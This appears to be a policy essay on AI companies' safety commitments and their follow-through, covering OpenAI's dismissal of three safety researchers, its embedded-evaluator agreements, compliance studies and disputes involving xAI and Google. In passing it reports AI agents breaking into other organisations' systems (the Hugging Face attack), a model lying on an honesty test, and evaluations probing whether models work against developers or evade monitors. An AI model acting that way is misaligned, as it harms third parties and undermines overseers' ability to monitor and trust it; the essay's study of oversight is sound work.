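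OpenAI first said on 1 October that the three researchers it had fired had broken its rules on sensitive information, partly in work with an outside evaluator, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. On 9 October its research leaders added that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, and that nobody had lost a job for raising safety concerns. Their statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, doesn't identify the sensitive information.

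Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that a manager told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no examples and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

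Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve that ability. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. They also urged the company to keep its promise about outside assessors.

Both sides connect the dismissals with communication to outsiders, but they disagree about whether the three broke the rules and whether that was the real reason. A company would have grounds to dismiss someone who passed trade secrets to an evaluator, and it might withhold the details for privacy reasons. But it could also act the same way to discourage contact with evaluators, so nobody outside can settle the disagreement without seeing the messages.

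Staff who have seen three colleagues dismissed over contacts with outsiders will probably answer an evaluator's questions more cautiously and volunteer less. Evaluators most need the information that staff volunteer, because they can't ask about a problem they have never heard of. Balesni wrote that former colleagues worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). He has an interest in the dispute, but the worry is plausible.

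### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, each of which has its own task:

- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether hard tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
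- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Goodfire fits the idea of an independent assessor least well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's help may still make OpenAI's models safer, but an adviser shouldn't count it as outside scrutiny.

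The table compares these terms with what Anthropic agreed with METR.

| | Anthropic and METR, October | OpenAI's four agreements, November |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce; METR's first phase covers one training run |
| Access to staff | Employees may talk to the team as to a colleague | OpenAI approves whom Apollo and Transluce can talk to; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
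| Access to systems | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, privileged material or architecture | Selected models, data and records for each task; no internal Slack |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no veto | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce can't publish results about models that are only used internally |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may criticise the redactions | At Apollo, confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |
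| Funding | METR's own (Anthropic pays Accenture) | METR takes no pay for risk assessments |
| Company's own rules | METR may report on the company's practices | None of the four checks whether OpenAI follows them |

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI says it offers assessors "deep access". Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that they could use some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. She also said assessors can ask to meet employees who aren't on the approved list.

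The agreements are a large advance in one respect, the time outside evaluators spend inside the company. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will spend a total of about 500 working days inside OpenAI, compared with at most 18 on site for the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Critics object mainly to what the assessors can't see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argued that interviews show outsiders what they have missed. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called METR's task extremely narrow. OpenAI partly concedes the point in a footnote, which describes the scope as narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment.

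All three dismissed researchers see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled that in his last week he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to bargain when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

The critics are right about the pledge, since an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to discuss work with a colleague and doesn't usually leave after six weeks. OpenAI's announcement cited its commitments under the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, which asks for much less than the pledge. He and Calvin both consider the agreements worthwhile if they are a first step.

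The rule about staff interviews shows why the difference matters. Suppose an OpenAI engineer told an Apollo assessor today about something like the missed warning of May 2026. Apollo could publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could tell the public so and explain how this limited its conclusions. That is a real protection, but the assessor would first have to be talking to an engineer who knew about the problem. At Anthropic, a METR researcher could hear about it from anyone who knew.

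These are still mostly the companies' descriptions of their own agreements. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but it had already been reviewing such reports for a year, so the reviews are little evidence of what the new access adds. Better evidence would be a finding that METR could have made only from inside, especially one that Anthropic would have preferred to keep private.

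### What moved the companies

Of the possible influences, a rival's example has the strongest evidence. Altman made his promise on the day Amodei published his essay, and it is hard to see why OpenAI would otherwise have chosen that day and that policy. But the example had much less influence on the contracts. Two months later, OpenAI still offered terms well below Anthropic's. A rival's example also can't explain why Anthropic went first.

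Both companies had just discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which probably made the executives more willing to act. But these incidents did not create outside access, because the four-company pilot and METR's three weeks at Anthropic had both taken place by March. OpenAI's summer trial began only a day after the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so it had probably arranged the visit beforehand.

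The effect of staff pressure is harder to isolate. Amodei's essay followed the departure of researchers who had warned publicly about the dangers of AI. One of them, Jacob Coxon, accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". In July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and both companies endorsed it. But according to the text in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories asked the US government to support ways of pacing AI development and did not ask for embedded evaluators. The letter may have persuaded executives that they had to act, without leading them to this measure. Some employees were also reacting to the incidents, so the two influences overlap.

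The companies probably chose evaluators because a proposal was ready. On 28 July METR published an outline of what outside investigators should ask after an incident, what access they might need and how they should share their findings. METR also had money, trained staff and a record of keeping secrets, so Amodei could promise a larger version of something Anthropic had already tried. Readiness alone was not enough, because METR had wanted formal access for years.

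METR's October proposal came too late to have caused Anthropic's agreement. Anthropic announced the agreement a day after the proposal, and the team already had access by then. METR may have made the same arguments in private. At OpenAI, the proposal gave critics a standard to measure the November terms against, and OpenAI acknowledged in writing that it had fallen short.

Press coverage is a weaker candidate. According to a source who spoke to Reuters, Anthropic had begun to relax its position on publication by 8 October, several days before Reuters reported the dispute, though Anthropic may have known that reporters were asking questions. California sued OpenAI in the same week as the November announcement, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but four contracts take longer than a week to negotiate, so the suit could have affected little more than the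 timing.

Google's and Meta's decisions could help separate these causes. Both companies took part in METR's early pilot and signed the White House accord. If they accept embedded evaluators without a crisis of their own, competition and a tested proposal will look more important. If they agree only after a serious incident, the July incidents will look decisive.

Anyone who wants better terms at OpenAI can try to influence several decisions in early 2027. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. METR and OpenAI still have to agree on the scope of a broader test of the company's monitors. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will also end, and someone will have to decide whether its team stays.

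An adviser could ask for one addition to each agreement. Transluce could check whether OpenAI carried out the safety review it requires before staff use a new model. METR could choose which internal systems its monitoring test covers. Apollo's team could interview any safety employee in private, without telling OpenAI whom it had met. OpenAI's lawyers will probably resist the private interviews most, and could reasonably ask that the team still clear any confidential details before publication.

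## Checking that an adopted practice is carried out

Suppose OpenAI lets Transluce check whether staff complete a safety review before they use a new model. Transluce would first need to know what counts as a completed review. If OpenAI decides that afterwards, it might accept a two-line email. The adviser and the company should therefore agree on what evidence is required when the company makes the promise, before anyone has a reason to argue about it.

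### Setting up the check

One page is usually enough to show whether a company is carrying out a practice. If it has promised to test every large model before staff use it, the signed results must show when the evaluators finished, and the access log must show when the first employee outside their team opened the model. If that employee opened the model before the evaluators finished, the company broke its promise, however good the tests were.

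A company that trains 40 model versions a year might offer the auditor a sample. If the auditor picks ten at random and finds that staff tested all of them, nine of the other 30 could still have gone untested, because a sample of ten would miss all nine about one time in 20. With so few versions, it is better to check every one.

Outsiders can't see the access log, but they can save a dated copy of every policy. In August 2025, xAI (2025) published a "Risk Management Framework" with thresholds it "may utilize". On 30 December, two days before California's law took effect, xAI (2025) retitled the framework and added "catastrophic risks" to the sentence describing its purpose. That sentence no longer mentions catastrophic risks in the version that took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026). The changes to this sentence may mean little, but someone who kept only the latest version could not look up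 what xAI had promised when it released an earlier model.

The next step is to compare each release with the policy in force that day. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several such comparisons by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. xAI's August policy ruled out deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own. Even if the exemption was justified, xAI should have written it into the policy before the release.

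Finally, the adviser can ask the person responsible for the practice which model it last covered, when that model's tests finished and what the team missed this quarter. These questions are more useful than "Are you complying?", which is easy to answer with a yes. Sometimes the person supposedly responsible will not know that the job is theirs.

The answers belong in one of five categories:

| Finding | Evidence it needs |
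|---|---|
| Done | A record that the checker or another outsider has seen |
| Claimed | The company's word, without a record |
| Not disclosed | No information either way |
| Not done | A record or an admission that staff missed the step |
| Not applicable | A promise that doesn't cover this company or model |

### What studies of compliance have measured

The largest study of conduct so far merges some of these categories. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed eight commitments since July 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and checked them against what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 percent of the 480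 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may not have carried out the item or may not have disclosed it. The study therefore measures openness much better than conduct. Apple documented four of the 30 items, so if its documents are accurate, it may have carried out anywhere from four to 30. For OpenAI, the range is 25 to 30.

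Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but the company scores it lists fit the lower figure.) A low score may not mean that a company neglects security, because it may have good security reasons to say little about its defences, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. The average for marking AI-generated content was misleadingly high, at 92 percent, partly because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically.

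Wang and colleagues also can't say whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6 percent, but the researchers suspect the first group's business already suited the promises. They recommend that companies report, six months after signing, what they did for each commitment. The report would be most useful if it also listed what the company was already doing when it signed.

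Other researchers have assessed what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies from 0 to 100 percent, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8.

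| Area | Median company | A company that copied the best text on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The right-hand column is the most useful for an adviser because every point in it comes from wording that some company has already published. The gap is widest in governance, where only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

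The totals are low partly because the researchers deliberately set their standard above current practice. They work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score. Rankings also depend on what a study counts. Meta finished a point above Google DeepMind here, while AI Lab Watch, which also assesses conduct, gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Anthropic's score is for the policy it had before it dropped its pledge to pause.

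### The Seoul deadline

The commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are easier to check because companies had to publish a framework by 10 February 2025. Nine days after that deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled their commitments in full. It gave six of them an F, and its highest grade was a B− for Anthropic. Meta was among the ten even though it had published a framework, so publishing one was not enough to meet the group's standard.

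Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, shows 11 with a published framework, counting a draft from xAI. By December METR counted 12, with Nvidia the only addition. Stelling and colleagues name six that had still published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

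xAI set itself a second deadline, 10 May 2025, for turning its draft into a final policy. It missed that too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported, and finished 102 days late.

The deadline seems to have worked on companies that were already willing to publish a framework. Only one more did so in the next ten months. An adviser who wants a deadline to matter to the others has to attach a consequence to it, such as a customer who will ask for the framework or a reporter who will list the companies that have published one.

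### What public documents cannot show

How much and how well a company writes will affect how careful it looks on paper. Stelling and colleagues admit that they can't tell a careful company that writes little from a careless one with good writers. They also can't tell whether a company has set its thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model, or hired auditors who lack the necessary skill.

Some facts almost never appear in public documents, such as how much computing power a safety team received, whether the chief executive read the test results before choosing a launch date, and how many staff used a model before anyone tested it. Checking them requires internal records, an employee who is free to talk, or an outsider with the kind of access METR now has at Anthropic.

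### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to half a dozen sources, the team never received anything close to 20 percent. The team's computing came from a budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and leaders routinely refused its requests for more between reviews. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

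One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little for three years and most in the fourth. Even 5 percent a year would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing over time, because the promise counted only computing the company had secured by July 2023. If the total doubled every year (an invented rate), an even split would give the team 5 percent of it in the first year and a little over 0.6 percent in the fourth.

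OpenAI did not reply to Kahn. That summer, a group of senators sent the company a letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, asking whether it was keeping the promise and, if not, what percentage it was allocating. OpenAI answered that it would continue to uphold the commitment, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. OpenAI added that the promise had always covered safety work across the company. Sam Altman then described the promise, in a post quoted by NDTV, as at least 20 percent for "safety efforts across the entire company".

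The original announcement partly supports OpenAI, because it says many teams would contribute. But it reserves the computing power for "superintelligence alignment" and describes the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Under Altman's wording, by contrast, a filter that blocks abusive requests to ChatGPT could count towards the 20 percent.

On this evidence, OpenAI did not do what its own team believed it had promised. It is much harder to prove that it broke the sentence it published. The sources knew what one team received, not what the whole company spent, and the four years don't end until July 2027. The following clause would have settled the matter:

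> By 5 July each year, we will give the Superalignment team at least 5 percent of the computing we had secured on 5 July 2023, measured in chip-hours. Safety work on current products does not count. The head of research will publish the starting figure now and, within 30 days of each 5 July, the amount used. If we close the team, we will name a successor that day to receive its share.

If the original promise had used this text, anyone could have seen the breach in the summer of 2024. That promise has some months left, so an adviser can still ask OpenAI for a running total.

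### Google and the report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

OpenAI's promise was unclear about the amount, while Google's was unclear about the date. In July 2023 Google and six other companies told the White House they would publish reports on "all new significant model public releases", including the safety tests they had run. At Seoul, Google also promised to be open about how it was carrying out its risk assessments.

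On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without a safety report. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that it would publish the report when the model became generally available. About three weeks later it published a short model card (a summary of a model's abilities, limits and tests), which critics said had too little detail on dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google maintained that it was meeting its commitments.

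The disagreement is over whether an "experimental" model that the public can use counts as a release, not over the dates. Neither promise specified this or set a deadline for the report. Google's reading that it doesn't count is hard to reconcile with the report's purpose, since an experimental model can give the same dangerous help as a finished one. The breach would have been clear if the promises had included one more sentence: "We will publish the full safety report before anyone outside the company and its testers can use the model, whatever we call the release."

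A similar dispute followed in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked for them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said it had also run additional evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro before Google announced it.

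The inference is plausible but unproven, because a model can also score higher when it has more time to reason. Google could prevent such arguments by giving the exact version tested and the test dates in each report, and by stating which version each product runs.

### Warning signs

Changed definitions are the easiest sign to find with old copies of a policy. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI replaced its "medium" limit on releases and said it would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar. xAI's draft policy had numerical limits on hacking ability, which Grok 4 exceeded. The final version, published the month after Grok 4 came out, omitted them.

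A company can also change what a rule means without editing it. In February 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cyberattack ability. Critics said this rating required safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were required only if the model could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. A company can say that a rule doesn't apply yet if the rule depends on something nobody can measure.

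Edits that a company doesn't highlight are harder to spot. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic made a promise about its next safety level, ASL-4, that it later changed. The web page listing past versions did not highlight the change, although it linked to a marked-up copy that discussed it. A checker should compare the full texts of the two versions instead of relying on the company's summary.

An empty post often weakens a practice more than an edit to the written policy does. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, stopped working after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, but an outsider would still have seen him on the staff list until he formally left the following May. By Kahn's account, the team had lost the only member with enough influence to get it computing power. At least eight more people had left by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The adviser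 can ask every few months who holds the post and when they last approved or refused something.

Tests that finish after the launch decision can't affect it. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, outsiders couldn't tell whether the tests came before the decision, after it or not at all. An Anthropic researcher called releasing the model without a report "reckless" in Fortune (2025). He worked for a competitor, but xAI had committed in its own policy to sharing safety test results.

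All of these signs can have innocent causes, since people change jobs and early thresholds are often poor. Timing helps to show whether a change is innocent. Rewriting a threshold a year before any model reaches it is probably routine, but a company that does so in the same month as a failed test should explain why.

### When a company retreats

The adviser may have misread the policy, so here too the first step is a private query to the company. The query should quote the clause, give the dates that seem to conflict with it, and ask for an answer within about ten working days. A second question can be worth sending, as it was with Deep Think.

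If the owner of the practice doesn't answer, the adviser can write to whoever oversees them. At OpenAI, the controlling nonprofit kept responsibility for safety when the company restructured. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, describes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as the most significant test of that arrangement.

The next step is to publish the complaint if the company stays silent or if other people are relying on the promise. Publicity can work quickly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI was the only company assessed that had published its whole whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after press reports about the policy's restrictive terms. The published complaint should include the old and new texts and the company's reply. It should say "not disclosed" where the evidence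 supports nothing stronger, because a false accusation of a breach will make later accusations easier to dismiss, even if they are true.

Sometimes the practice itself is flawed. If MASK really is a poor test for coding models, xAI should replace it with a better one. A revision is acceptable if the company gives a reason, names the replacement and applies the change only to models it has not yet tested. Advisers can also ask whether the company would have made the same change if its model had passed. Helping with an honest revision may save most of the practice, whereas insisting on the original text may lead the company to delete its promise altogether, as some food companies did with their cage-free pledges.

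Law is the slowest choice unless the promise is already in a framework that California can enforce, in which case the adviser can send the evidence to the state's Attorney General. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework, so a vague clause will probably fail there too.

### Whether laws lock in good practice or freeze weak versions of it

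Supporters of legislation argue that a voluntary practice lasts only as long as the company finds it convenient. A law keeps a company from quietly dropping the practice and binds its competitors too, so a careful company no longer falls behind them by following it.

Critics answer that companies commit to less in writing when a court can read it. Gallagher points out, for instance, that Anthropic's separate compliance framework for California sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding precautions to them. An auditor who checked Anthropic against that framework would probably pass the company. Legislators who write today's practices into law may also end up requiring tests that soon stop being informative, as quick biology tests did for Anthropic.

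The thin framework is good evidence that companies will choose the weakest text a law accepts, but weaker evidence that the law froze their safety commitments, because Anthropic kept its fuller policy alongside it. Moving the pause pledge into the legal document would not have protected the pledge, since a company can rewrite that document too. So far, the law has mainly made it a firm duty to publish.

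Laws can also grow stronger, as they did when Illinois added the audits that California had dropped. That would be much harder if Congress stopped states from going further. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. Such a statute would lock in a weak version, as critics fear.

A law could avoid much of this by fixing only the duties that don't go out of date, such as publishing before release, naming the version tested and letting an outsider see the records. Someone other than the companies could then write and update the technical standards. American accounting works roughly this way, with a private board of experts writing the rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission overseeing the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version for AI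 in which government sets the required outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop methods for achieving them. The licensing would need care, because a company free to choose its standard-setter would be tempted to pick the most lenient one.
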